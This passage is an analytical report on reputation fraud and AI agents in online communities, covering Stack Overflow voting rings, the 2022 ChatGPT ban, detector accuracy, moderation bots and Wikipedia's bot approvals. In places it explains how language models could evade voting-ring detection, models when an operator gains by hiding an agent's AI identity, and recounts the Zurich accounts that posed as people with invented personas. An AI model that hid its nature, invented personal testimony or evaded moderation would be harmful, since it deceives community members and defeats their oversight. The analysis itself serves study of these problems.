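Here *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of answers exchanged between members *i* and *j*, *k*ᵢ is the number of links *i* has, and *m* is the number of links in the graph. The last term is 1 if the two belong to the same community and 0 otherwise. The expression in square brackets is the number of answers a pair exchanged minus the number expected by chance. After two rounds, Ana and Ben have exchanged 4 answers and have 8 links each. In a graph with 50,331 links, the number expected by chance is 8 × 8 ÷ 100,662, or about 0.0006, so the algorithm is likely to put them in the same community.

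Most communities found in this way are innocent. The researchers flagged a community only if it had no links to anyone outside and met a further criterion for speed, acceptance or repeated content. They then checked the flagged members' score histories for points that Stack Overflow had taken away.

| Further test for an isolated community | Communities flagged | Accounts checked | Accounts that had lost points |
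|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8 answers, all within 24 hours of the question | 37 | 111 | 73% |
| At least 10 answers, all accepted | 29 | 64 | 69% |
| Near-identical questions | 33 | 81 | 41% |
| Near-identical questions and near-identical answers | 6 | 16 | 62% |

Ana, Ben and Cleo would fail the tests for speed and acceptance after two rounds, when they have exchanged 12 answers. Dana and Eli would probably escape detection. If neither answers the other's questions, they don't enter the graph, and if they do answer each other, some of the answers will probably take days or go unaccepted.

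However, they are less safe than they appear. Because the graph includes only mutual pairs, it seems to show no link between Dana and someone Dana has helped a hundred times but who has never answered Dana. Two busy specialists who happen to answer eight of each other's questions promptly could therefore look isolated, even though most of their work is for strangers.

### How much the lost points prove

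Stack Overflow had been looking for false votes for years. In *More voting anomalies* (2009), it announced that it could automatically detect sockpuppets, its word for Sybil accounts, and would delete those used for voting and cancel their votes. It would also cancel votes in patterns too far from the statistical norm. The company kept its methods secret so that members could not work around them.

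Mazloomzadeh and colleagues did not know these methods and could not see the votes, so the overlap between the accounts they suspected and those the site suspected is impressive. At least one member had lost points in 30 of the 37 communities flagged for fast answers, and in 80 per cent of those 30 the site had acted while the members were still exchanging answers. The comparison cannot measure how many rings both the researchers and the site missed.

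Losing points does not prove fraud. A "voting corrected" entry appears in a member's history when a single account votes on many of the member's posts in a short time, which an enthusiastic reader who has just discovered the member's work can do. A "user was removed" entry appears when the site deletes an account that had voted for the member, which may happen simply because the account's owner asked to leave. The researchers accept this and call the accounts probable frauds.

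This uncertainty matters most for their second algorithm, which looks for sudden gains. It compares the points each member gained between two data releases, about three months apart, with the average for active members, about 15 points. The strictest setting flagged 1,858 members who had gained more than about 1,965 points. The researchers checked 91 of them and found that 87 per cent had lost points at some time. However, a popular expert who reached the daily cap every day could also gain about 1,965 points in ten days.

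The probable frauds found in this way averaged 19,190 points, of which the site had removed 147, or 0.8 per cent. This is weak evidence of fraud, because anyone with well over a thousand upvotes is likely to have received a few from accounts that no longer exist. Those found through the graph had lost more points, 260 on average, from much lower scores averaging 5,501, which is better evidence. No member the researchers checked was flagged by both algorithms.

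### What an honest score measures

Even a score without false votes is an imperfect guide to expertise. Wang and colleagues examined 93,053 members who had at least 1,000 points in March 2017. Of these members, 78.5 per cent had earned most of their points from upvotes on answers, but 13.8 per cent had earned most of theirs by asking questions, even though an upvote on a question was then worth only 5 points. One member had 1,926 points after asking three questions and writing one answer, and 92 per cent of those points came from a single question.

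Scores also depend heavily on a few successful answers. The median member had earned 12 per cent of their points from their best answer and nothing from 35 per cent of their answers. One answer with 27,928 upvotes was worth more than 279,000 points, a total that only 105 members exceeded. By contrast, Jon Skeet, the first member to pass a million points, earned his from 34,077 answers that averaged about 11 upvotes each.

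An article from Singapore Management University adds that reputation combines points from every subject, so it does not show what someone is an expert in. Members may know about these flaws and still rely on the scores. *Gaming Expertise Metrics* (2023), which draws on interviews with 14 users, suggests that people may accept scores as relevant measures of expertise because the platforms depend so heavily on scores.

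Amendola and colleagues provide the best evidence that a reputation score reflects how much someone posts. They inferred members' gender from names and countries and found that women averaged 973 points and men 1,529. Women had also written fewer answers, an average of 20.2 to men's 29.6, so both groups had roughly 50 points per answer. The researchers then asked five language models to choose the best answer to questions that both men and women had answered. When a model disagreed with the asker's choice, it was about as likely to prefer a man's answer to a woman's as the reverse, with a difference of less than 1.7 percentage points. They concluded that the reputation gap came mainly from activity rather than quality. Men's answers received slightly higher average scores, however, so activity may not explain the whole gap.

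In the same data, the accepted answer was the longest 63 per cent of the time, compared with a little under half expected by chance. Amendola and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that members are more likely to upvote someone who already has a high score, regardless of the quality of the post. Points gained through a voting ring can therefore attract genuine upvotes.

Wang and colleagues suggest replacing the total with a v-index, the largest number *v* for which a member has written *v* answers with at least *v* upvotes each. A single very popular answer would then add little to a member's score. The index would also hinder small rings, since each account has one vote per post. Ana, Ben and Cleo could not raise one another's index above 2, however many answers they wrote, and reaching 20 would take a ring of at least 21 accounts. The index would still favour people who post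 a lot.

### Which steps software makes cheaper

People seem to have committed most of the fraud that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe. The meta posts mention friends, colleagues and members with second accounts, and the data end in March 2019, before language models could write a passable answer. As in Maze, some of the flagged accounts may still have been automated.

For a ring of people, writing the posts takes the most effort. Ana, Ben and Cleo need 324 posts to reach 3,000 points each, and that much writing tempts people to copy, so repeated content is a useful clue. A language model could write all 324 in an afternoon without repeating itself. A script could also wait more than a day before answering, leave some answers unaccepted and exchange a few answers with outsiders. Together these steps would defeat every graph test in the study with almost no effort.

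The votes are harder to disguise, because a ring gains nothing unless its accounts vote for one another. Software helps hide them mainly by running more accounts. In a ring of three, each account gives each partner half of the votes it casts within the ring, but in a ring of fifty it can give each partner about 2 per cent. The operator still has to open fifty accounts and keep the site from connecting them.

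An agent may not need a voting ring to gain reputation. An upvote adds 10 points and a downvote removes only 2, so its score rises as long as more than one vote in six is an upvote. Members also lose a point each time they downvote one of its answers. If one answer in five receives a single upvote and the rest receive no votes, an agent can reach the daily cap by posting 100 answers a day. Software can sustain that rate, though few people could. Machine-written answers began to appear on the site in large numbers as soon as ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

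## Machine-written answers on Stack Overflow and the ban on them

Machine-written answers can earn points on Stack Overflow very quickly, but experts still have to check them one at a time. Suppose a careful programmer writes two answers in an hour, while someone else pastes questions into a language model and posts 60. If the programmer's answers get one upvote each, the programmer earns 20 points. If 18 of the 60 machine-written answers get one upvote each and the rest get no votes, the person who posted them earns 180. If an expert needs ten minutes to check each answer, checking the programmer's answers takes 20 minutes and checking the machine-written ones takes ten hours.

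Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Didn't Start the Fire* that many newcomers posted AI-generated answers to gain points quickly. They read 2,070 messages from the network's policy forum and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. Long-term contributors called the practice spam or "copy-and-paste abuse", but these contributors were describing other people's motives, and some newcomers may have had different ones. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *SOGPTSpotter* that many people were experimenting with ChatGPT and lacked the expertise to check what it produced. Most of what follows therefore concerns people who copied text from a chatbot, not automated agents, though the same incentive would apply to agents, which could post faster.

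### The ban of December 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within days Stack Overflow's moderators announced a temporary ban on posting its answers. According to Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*, the moderators wrote that ChatGPT's answers were too rarely correct and that posting them was "substantially harmful" to the site and to people looking for correct answers.

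ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* reports that members had posted thousands of machine-written answers, and that spotting a bad one often took a detailed read by someone who knew the subject. The volume had "effectively swamped" the volunteers who look after quality. The ban applied even to posts that would otherwise have been acceptable, and the moderators planned to settle a final policy with staff and users.

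A rule against wrong answers would have left the volunteers with just as much to read. The moderators could avoid most of that reading by banning all machine-written answers, but only if they could recognise one without checking its content.

Ma and colleagues give an example of a convincing wrong answer. When ChatGPT was asked how to undo the latest commit (a saved set of changes) in the version-control program Git, it recommended a nonexistent command, "git delete commit", and explained in numbered steps how to use it.

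Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, measured how common such errors were. They chose 517 questions from the site, balanced by popularity, age and type (conceptual, how-to or debugging). They put each question to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and compared its answer sentence by sentence with the one the asker had accepted. Of ChatGPT's answers, 52 per cent contained incorrect information and 77 per cent were wordier than the human ones.

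They also asked 12 programmers to compare answers from the two sources. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35 per cent of the time, often because it was thorough and well phrased, and they overlooked errors in ChatGPT's answers 39 per cent of the time. Twelve people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that votes were a poor safeguard, since a reader who misses an error may well upvote the answer. Models have improved greatly since then, so the 52 per cent is a historical figure. Better models weaken the moderators' first reason for the ban more than their second, because a reader who doesn't know whether an answer is right still has to check it.

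### Detectors and false accusations

Under the ban, Stack Overflow's moderators could immediately suspend an account for 30 days for using ChatGPT. Stack Exchange, the company behind Stack Overflow, withdrew that power on 29 May 2023. In a private instruction to moderators that it published two months later, Stack Exchange (2023) said it had tested GPT detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. It used posts from before ChatGPT's release, so any positive result was a mistake. The detectors flagged 32 per cent of the posts, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points.

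Combining detectors did not solve the problem. Accepting a positive result from either of two detectors raised the error rate to around 50 per cent, while requiring both to be positive lowered it to about 12 per cent. Two detectors that each made errors 32 per cent of the time, independently of each other, would give similar rates of 54 per cent (1 − 0.68²) and 10 per cent (0.32²).

When people write most of the answers, even a 12 per cent error rate can mean that most flags are wrong. Suppose language models wrote 50 of 1,000 answers and the detectors caught all 50. They would also flag 12 per cent of the 950 human answers, or 114, so people would have written about seven in ten of the flagged answers.

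The company also worried about who was being accused. It cited research in which detectors misclassified between 45 and 80 per cent of writing by non-native English speakers. It could not identify non-native speakers on its sites, so it compared countries. Users in Pakistan had received 3.6 times as many suspensions for ChatGPT use as their participation would predict. The ratio was 2.7 for Bangladesh, 1.75 for India and 0.6 for the United States.

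The company blamed the detectors for this pattern. One member replied that people in some countries might have used ChatGPT more, and that remains possible given the country figures. It is also unclear how much moderators relied on detectors. According to Wu and colleagues, moderators said they mainly used their own rules of thumb. The company answered that users had developed their instincts from the signals of the same faulty detectors, so their intuition was suspect too.

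The instruction therefore allowed moderators to accept only an author's voluntary admission as evidence. Obvious remnants of a chatbot's output, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff date, counted as an admission. Moderators could still suspend someone for repeatedly posting poor answers, but judging quality required the expert reading that the ban had been meant to avoid.

### The moderators' strike

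The company published a shorter policy the next day, and moderators objected that it did not match what they had been told in private. They used a private Discord channel to organise a strike, which they launched publicly on 5 June 2023. Strikers stopped moderating, and many ordinary users stopped asking, answering and voting. A moderator told Wu and colleagues that the queues on Stack Overflow, the largest site, would fill up immediately without moderators, which gave the moderators there the most leverage.

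The two sides described the strike's size differently. IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023) quotes a company vice-president, Philippe Beaudette, who called the strikers a "small number of moderators (22%)". A striking moderator known as Mithical replied that the 127 moderators involved made up most, if not all, of the network's most active teams. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the most active teams could contain only a minority of the network's moderators. Beaudette also said the use of detectors had coincided with a steep rise in suspensions of people who had posted little or nothing before.

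Wu and colleagues conclude that AI set off the strike but was not its only cause. In 2019 the company had removed a well-known moderator without warning, and several others had resigned in protest. In 2023 it also stopped publishing the regular download of the network's content, which contributors regarded as free knowledge. A former moderator thought that the same dispute over AI would not have led to a strike in 2015. The researchers interviewed former employees but no current ones, so they report the community's grievances more fully than the company's reasoning.

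Negotiators reached an agreement in early August 2023. Stack Exchange withdrew the May instruction, and Beaudette apologised to moderators who had felt accused of racism. Under an interim policy, moderators could act on one strong sign that a post was machine-written or on several weak ones. They did not have to submit evidence each time but had to be able to give their reasons if the company's community managers asked.

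The list of signs is secret, like the site's methods for finding false votes. The company was willing to publish it, but the moderators voted against publication because people could use the list to avoid detection. As a result, an accused member cannot properly contest the evidence, and outsiders cannot measure how often moderators are wrong.

The company also tested a banner reminding members, before they posted, that Stack Overflow does not allow AI-generated answers. In a February update, Stack Exchange (2024) reported that members flagged fewer posts as machine-written and that the number of answers did not change significantly. Some posters may only have disguised their answers better, but the banner cost almost nothing and did not require accusing anyone. The company then offered it to every site in the network.

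Stack Overflow's ban on AI-generated content began as a temporary measure and is still in force, though other sites in the network can make their own exceptions. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes an experiment called Answer Assistant, limited at first to sites whose moderators agreed to take part. A language model drafts an answer, which stays hidden until members have "verified, edited and curated" it. Experts still have to read the drafts, but each site can decide how many they receive.

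### What changed after the ban

Moderators wanted the ban to protect the quality of answers. Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and colleagues, in *Unraveling the Impact*, tested whether it did by comparing Stack Overflow with r/AskProgramming, a Reddit forum that had no such ban. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change on Reddit from the change on Stack Overflow:

effect = (*S*after − *S*before) − (*R*after − *R*before).

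In a hypothetical example, if the average answer grew by 20 words on Stack Overflow and by 5 on Reddit, the estimated effect would be 15 words. Subtracting Reddit's increase removes the influence of anything that affected both sites equally.

After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more complex in language and more positive in tone than those on Reddit, and they received more upvotes. The style of questions did not noticeably change. But members posted fewer questions and answers, and a supplementary analysis suggested that fewer people were contributing for the first time.

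The longer answers are surprising because Kabir and colleagues had found that ChatGPT was usually wordier than people, so removing its answers should have made the average answer shorter. Borwankar and colleagues propose that people put more effort into showing what they knew once AI-generated content was restricted. They found direct support for this in a scenario experiment with 440 participants.

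The effects of the ban are hard to separate from those of ChatGPT itself, because the two arrived within days of each other. The method assumes that Stack Overflow and Reddit would otherwise have changed in the same way. But a chatbot can replace a reference site more easily than a discussion forum, so people may have left Stack Overflow for ChatGPT even without the ban. The researchers' results held when checked against Italy's temporary nationwide ban on ChatGPT, but that ban took the tool away from everyone, whereas Stack Overflow only prohibited posting its output.

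Upvotes per answer may also have risen without the answers getting better, because the same readers were sharing their votes among fewer answers.

### SOGPTSpotter

The detectors that the company tested in 2023 used only the text of a post. Ma and colleagues built SOGPTSpotter to use the question as well. It prompts GPT-4 Turbo to answer the question in the thorough, formal style typical of machine-written answers, then measures how similar the suspect answer is to this reference answer.

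To compare two texts, a neural network turns each into a list of numbers, or vector. The distance *D* between them is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so texts that the network treats as alike have a distance near zero. The researchers trained the network on sets of three answers to the same question: the reference, another machine answer and a human one. For each set, training tries to reduce the loss

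*L* = max(0, *D*(reference, machine) − *D*(reference, human) + 0.6).

If the machine answer is at a distance of 0.2 and the human one at 0.5, the loss is 0.3, and training adjusts the network to separate them further. Once the human answer is at 0.8 or beyond, the loss is zero and training makes no adjustment for that set.

The final test used 600 questions, each with one human and one machine answer.

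| Detector | Accuracy | Machine answers caught, of 600 | Human answers wrongly flagged, of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 80.25% | 450 | 87 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the same data | 95.87% | 585 | 35 |
| SOGPTSpotter | 97.67% | 580 | 8 |

By the rates that Ma and colleagues report, SOGPTSpotter wrongly flagged about 1.3 per cent of human answers. At those rates, it would catch 48 of the 50 machine-written answers in the earlier example of 1,000 answers and wrongly flag about 13 human ones. About one accusation in five would still be false, compared with the earlier seven in ten.

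Its error rate on real newcomers could be higher, because the human answers in the test were accepted ones with more than five upvotes, written by members with more than 1,000 points. The test largely leaves out people with no record on the site, who were one of the company's concerns in 2023, along with people writing in a second language. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote both the reference answers and the machine answers, which makes them easier to match than a newer model's output would be. Short answers are hard to tell apart because a machine and a person may write nearly the same two sentences.

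The researchers also tried the detector on recent posts, and Stack Overflow's moderators removed 47 that it had flagged. The removals show that moderators found the flags useful, but they don't confirm that a machine wrote all 47 posts, since nobody had an independent record of who or what wrote them.

### The bots that members welcomed

Stack Overflow had accepted software in its moderation long before ChatGPT. A group of members called SOBotics has built bots for the site since 2016. The best known, Natty, looks for posts in the answer box that don't answer anything, such as a thank-you note or "I have this problem too". An article on the company's blog by Stack Overflow describes the arrangement, which works as follows:

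1. Natty examines answers and picks out those that look like non-answers.
2. It reports them in a chatroom, where volunteers can review them, and lists them on a dashboard.
3. If it is sufficiently confident, it also flags the post on Stack Overflow itself.
4. A person looks at the flag and either marks it as helpful or declines it.

Natty got permission for the third step only in February 2017, after its developers talked to the company's staff. By its third anniversary it had helped find more than 150,000 non-answers. People had marked almost 17,000 of its automatic flags as helpful and declined five. GPT detectors never came close to that record, although it covers only the cases in which Natty's confidence was highest, and reviewers may be inclined to agree with a bot that is usually right.

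Natty has the easier task of flagging posts that are not answers, such as thank-you notes. A reviewer can recognize these at a glance, so each flag takes only seconds to check. A wrong flag also does little harm, because the reviewer declines it and the post stays up.

Other SOBotics bots divide the work in a similar way. FireAlarm uses machine learning to find low-quality questions as soon as they appear, and members decide whether to close them. SOCVFinder lets members sort questions that already have votes for closure, so they can deal with the most urgent first. Heat Detector looks for rude comments and reports repeat offenders to moderators. The group was also working on a bot to find sockpuppets and other voting fraud.

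Guttenberg, which detects plagiarism, comes closest to what moderators needed in 2022. Like a GPT detector, it checks where an answer came from rather than whether it is right, and moderators have used it to catch members who earned points by repeatedly copying other people's work. But moderators can compare a copied answer with the original, while a machine-written answer usually has no original.

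These bots still depend on the goodwill of the volunteers who run them. SmokeDetector, a spam detector run by another group of members, was offline during the 2023 strike. Replying to Stack Exchange's August announcement, one member wrote that spam had become noticeably more common in those two months, and that moderators on some sites could not keep up without SmokeDetector even if they worked around the clock.

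## How people treat an account they know to be a bot

Stack Overflow's members welcomed Natty, which was openly a bot, but banned answers copied from ChatGPT, even correct ones. Natty and the people using ChatGPT were doing different jobs, so these cases don't show whether reputation depends on the work itself or on who did it. A better test would keep the work the same and change only who people believe did it.

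### One bot with two identities

In *Among the Machines* (2016), Murgia, Janssens and colleagues used a bot to answer Stack Overflow questions about Git error messages. The bot posed as a person in the first run and openly identified itself as a machine in the second. The two versions worked in the same way, but members reacted quite differently to them. *Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot* (2020) describes the result as a "clear negative bias" against the bot.

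The abstract by Murgia and colleagues gives no totals for answers, votes, reputation or sanctions in either run. Even with those totals, the design would limit what the trial can show. Because the declared run came second, other changes between the runs, such as different questions or more alert moderators, could have affected the reactions. If the numbers were small, chance could also explain a difference. For example, if members had upvoted 10 of 20 answers in one run and 5 of 20 in the other, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. One bot working on one subject also can't show how members treat bots in general.

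Git errors still suit the test well. A reader can run the suggested command and see whether the error goes away, so the author's identity should matter less than it would for an opinion. But the reader must first decide whether to risk running the command, and may have good reason to trust an unfamiliar bot less than a person.

The bot in the 2020 study got a better reception. It proposed refactorings, which tidy up code without changing what the code does. The project's developers approved 71.4 per cent of its proposals and rejected none. They said they had been as critical as they would be with a person, although people don't always notice their own biases. The bot may have fared better because reviewers have to read the code, whereas Stack Overflow voters can react to the name above an answer.

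### Awards from a person and from a bot

Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, tested bots as givers of recognition. Between April 2025 and January 2026, their software looked for recent posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users in 12 general-interest Reddit communities. It randomly assigned each of 2,442 contributions to one of nine conditions, with 263 to 275 in each. One group received nothing. The other eight received an award from either an apparent person or an obvious bot, with one of four reasons:

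- the recipient's clear reasoning and logic
- the recipient's emotional tone and empathy
- the recipient's moral intuition and integrity
- a lottery that the contribution had won.

The award cost a dollar and put a public badge on the contribution. Only the recipient saw who had given it and why. The same software controlled both kinds of account, but the bot's messages began "I'm a bot, beep boop", while the other accounts' messages greeted the recipient as a "Reddit stranger".

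The results did not follow the pattern the researchers expected, in which bots would have more influence when they praised logic or held a lottery, and people would have more when they praised feelings or morals. The clearest difference was in private replies, most of which were friendly thank-you notes. Recipients were significantly more likely to reply to an account that appeared to be a person, and so few replied to the bot that the researchers could not compare its four reasons for giving awards. Even the apparent person received fewer replies for a lottery award than for praising someone's logic or morals. A software developer interviewed for *Don't Disturb Me* (Wessel et al., 2021) said that thanks from a non-human felt less sincere, and Reddit's users may feel the same about a bot's praise.

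None of the awards made people significantly more active over the next 12 hours. Lottery awards from the bot appeared to make them less active. These recipients wrote fewer posts and comments (*p* = 0.027) and fewer words (*p* = 0.009) than people who had received nothing. Among those who wrote enough to analyse, the tone was also less positive (*p* = 0.037). Everyone tended to slow down, because the researchers had picked people who had just been active, but this group slowed down more.

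The effect was small. The researchers used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every recipient with every member of the control group. The test's statistic, *U*, divided by the number of pairs, is the share of pairs in which the recipient's activity held up better, with ties counting as half. Groups of about 271 people make about 73,600 pairs. *U* was 32,802.5 for posts and comments and 32,077.5 for words, so the shares were about 45 and 44 per cent. A share of 50 per cent would mean no effect.

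It may also be a chance result. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for the number of comparisons they made but reported uncorrected figures. With eight kinds of award to compare with the control group, their planned method would require the smallest *p* to be below 0.00625 (0.05 ÷ 8), but it was 0.009. They also report no significant difference between lottery awards from the bot and those from an apparent person, and the bot's awards for logic, empathy and morals did not significantly reduce activity. If the effect is real, it could come largely from receiving a meaningless award.

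An earlier Reddit experiment found that anonymous awards encouraged people to contribute. Oda and colleagues suggest that Reddit's later changes to its award system may have made awards less meaningful, or that their groups were too small to detect a benefit.

### When a label makes little difference

People may use a bot's contribution without giving the bot credit. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) asked groups of four or five people to discuss for ten minutes whether healthcare should use AI. A bot called Alex compared each conversation with a prepared list of arguments and, after two, five and eight minutes, posted an argument that nobody had raised. In the second of two experiments, with 2,611 participants, the researchers varied how Alex appeared.

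| How the bot appeared | Average number of distinct arguments per group |
|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 |
| Participant | 16.2 |
| AI participant | 16.4 |
| Moderator | 17.4 |
| AI moderator | 16.6 |

Groups with a bot moderator labelled as AI used an average of 0.8 fewer arguments than groups with an unlabelled one. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was 40 per cent of the unlabelled moderator's advantage over having no bot, so the result doesn't rule out that the label reduced the number of arguments.

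The chatroom had no votes or reputation, so Alex only needed people to take up its arguments. On a site like Stack Overflow, an agent also needs people to reward it with points. The chatroom results therefore don't rule out a bias against declared bots on Stack Overflow.

### Popularity without work

*People are Strange when you're a Stranger* (Aiello, Deplano and colleagues, 2014) describes a bot that became popular on aNobii, a social network for book lovers, without contributing anything. The researchers had been using an empty account called lajello to collect data from members' profiles. After the site changed a default setting in July 2010, each visit left lajello's name in the member's private guestbook. The software visited every profile it could reach about twice a month, and people began writing to it.

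By the end, lajello had received 2,435 public messages from 1,263 people, and 211 members had added it as a contact. Only one account, a well-known writer's, had received messages from more people. Its visits clearly caused the attention, since messages arrived in bursts after each round of visits, almost stopped when the researchers paused the software for several months, and resumed when they restarted it.

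The account had no books, reviews or personal details, yet it also ranked between the 96th and 99th percentiles on PageRank and a similar measure. Like EigenTrust, both should be harder to manipulate than a simple count.

The researchers then had lajello send members about 3,000 messages, each suggesting someone to add as a contact. About 6 per cent of the suggestions worked, although the rate was 52 per cent among the 361 recipients who added anyone in the next 36 hours. Some people may never have seen their message, because the site's administrators soon suspended the account and deleted its messages. Suggestions worked better on people who had previously written to lajello, perhaps because familiarity bred trust, although those people may just have been more sociable.

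Many members took lajello for a person, and rumours that it was a bot spread only towards the end. Its popularity is therefore weak evidence of how people treat a declared bot, but it shows that a points system that counts attention can reward an agent for being noticed. Other members saw this, and some set up empty accounts that visited profiles in the same way.

### What the Zurich accounts gained by hiding

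The University of Zurich's accounts on r/ChangeMyView also passed as people, but they had to persuade people to earn deltas. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, they received 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7 per cent. The team reported much higher rates for its two best methods after excluding deleted posts, but 7.7 per cent is still almost three times the 2.7 per cent rate for human comments.

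The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, also compares the accounts with individual members who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. By success rate, the personalised replies would have ranked in the 99th percentile.

No account declared itself a bot, so the experiment can't show how much of this they would have lost by doing so. A label would also have ruled out many of the arguments, because readers would have had no reason to believe software's claims of personal experience. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 65 per cent of the comments they examined drew authority from supposed personal experience. One account, for example, claimed to have worked as a surrogate mother when arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy.

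The CMV Mod Team objected that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent and had used their posting histories to profile them. The moderators also wrote that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" authorised by the university's ethics commission to personalised ones without consulting the commission again. The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that study participants must know about the risks, even low ones.

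404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the ethics committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and fully obey the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the team neither informed participants nor followed the forum's rules. It also falsely stated in its instructions to the profiling model that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

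The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that a person had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. People who manipulate a forum hide it, so an experiment with labelled accounts could not have shown whether members would notice a hidden one. But the need for secrecy does not explain why the accounts had to pose as abuse survivors. The moderators also noted that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without involving anyone who had not agreed to take part. That method can compare the quality of arguments but not test whether live members would detect a bot.

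The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but initially defended publication because it judged the risks minimal and the findings important. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers apologised and permanently stopped using the data.

### Why an operator might hide an agent

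An operator deciding whether to declare an agent has to weigh the points it would lose against the chance that the community will catch it. Suppose an agent would earn *H* points in a month if members took it for a person and *D* if it declared itself. A hidden account survives the month with probability *s* and loses everything if the site bans it. On average, hiding earns more when

*sH* > *D*, or *s* > *D*/*H*.

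If declaring itself would reduce the agent's points by 40 per cent, *D*/*H* is 0.6, and hiding earns more points on average if the account has a better than 60 per cent chance of surviving. Of the 34 Zurich accounts, 13 (38 per cent) survived Reddit's shadow-bans. At that survival rate, hiding would earn more only if declaring reduced an agent's points by more than 62 per cent, so Reddit's defences could make declaring the better choice.

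On a site that removes every declared agent, *D* is zero, so any chance of avoiding removal makes hiding worthwhile. The r/ChangeMyView moderators forbid only undisclosed bots, but they said they would have refused the Zurich experiment if the researchers had asked first. Stack Exchange's May 2023 instruction created an even stronger incentive to hide, because it relied on authors' own admissions, which made staying quiet safer than being honest.

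Operators also have more reason to hide their bots when they run many accounts. If an operator opens 34 hidden accounts and 13 survive, those 13 can collect far more points than one declared account. An operator who openly ran 34 accounts would probably attract complaints long before earning that many points. A ban matters little if the operator can quickly open another account, but it is more serious if the banned account had built up a reputation over months.

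The formula leaves out penalties that fall on the operator. The Zurich researchers faced a warning, a legal threat and the loss of their study, but only after they told the moderators what they had done. An anonymous operator who never confessed would probably have avoided all three. However, six months into the award experiment, Reddit shadow-banned two of the automated accounts posing as people, while the other accounts continued without disruption.

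### The case for labels

An agent that declares itself a bot may lose some of its points for reasons other than prejudice. Readers often use what they know about an author as evidence. They can learn something from a surrogate mother's account of surrogacy that they can't learn from invented testimony, and a delta awarded for invented testimony makes the agent's score misleading. When readers can check an answer directly, as with a Git command, the bot label is less informative, and marking the answer down because of it is harder to defend.

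Labels also let people decide whether to talk to a machine. The r/ChangeMyView moderators call their forum "a decidedly human space" and object to undisclosed AI on principle, however good its arguments are. In Oda and colleagues' experiment, people sent friendly private messages to a script they thought was another user, and most of them would presumably have wanted to know that it was a script.

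Without labels, members may also start to suspect one another. A commenter on Retraction Watch's report wrote that they were willing to change their mind online only when they felt they were talking to a person, and that nobody could persuade them if AI accounts were common. Honest human members would then lose influence because of agents they had nothing to do with.

Oda and colleagues conclude that labelling bots is essential and would strengthen participation and trust. Their experiment supports the premise that people respond differently to apparent humans and bots, but it did not test whether labelling a community's bots increases participation. The only effect on activity they found for a labelled bot was a reduction.

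A labeling rule also does nothing about operators who ignore it. If only honest operators label their agents, and members rate labeled agents lower, dishonest operators gain an advantage. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure alone is not enough and that auditors should examine how AI systems make themselves seem credible. An audit of the Zurich accounts could have found the invented identities, but only if someone had first identified the accounts as automated.

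Some communities have made it easier for a declared bot to earn approval. Reddit's informal guidelines for bots, the "Bottiquette", encourage developers to put "bot" in an account's name, and users can reward a bot they like with a "good bot" vote. On Stack Overflow, Natty, which worked openly as a bot, gained permission to flag posts automatically. Such permissions give an agent more to gain by declaring itself. A community can reserve them for bots whose operators it knows, as Wikipedia does by requiring bots to work from separate accounts.

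## How Wikipedia approves and supervises bots

On 14 February 2013, Adam Shoreland asked English Wikipedia's volunteers to let a bot called Addbot delete links from their articles to articles on the same subject in other languages. Shoreland worked for Wikimedia Deutschland, a German organisation that supports Wikipedia, and had already made 31 requests for Addbot. A shared database called Wikidata had begun to store the links between languages, which made the copies in the articles redundant. Addbot would look up each article in Wikidata and remove only the links it found there.

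Within two days, the Bot Approvals Group, the volunteers who approve or refuse bot tasks on English Wikipedia, approved Shoreland's task for Addbot. Between 5 and 25 March, Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) recount in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* that Shoreland also obtained approval from other language editions, and that the work finished as planned without major objections.

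### From request to approval

Under Wikipedia's bot policy as of May 2024, each approval covers one task, not an operator or a program in general. In the request, the operator describes what the bot will do, how often and how fast it will run, and whether a person will supervise it. The operator also links to discussions in which editors agreed they wanted the work done. The operator must be an editor in good standing with experience in that kind of task. Wikipedia's *Not ready to be a bot operator* explains that volunteers close some requests early because the applicant lacks this experience.

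Vague requests also fail. *Factors Influencing Approval of Wikipedia Bots*, by Dalgali and Crowston, describes a request for a bot to make repetitive edits that would be tedious by hand, a purpose shared by nearly every bot. A reviewer refused the request and advised the applicant to spend some time editing normally first.

Any editor can comment on a request, and reviewers sometimes invite people who know the subject. In 2024, when an operator proposed a bot to help find copyright violations, a reviewer alerted two editors who worked on copyright, according to Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/CopyPatrolBot*. A member of the approvals group then granted a 30-day trial.

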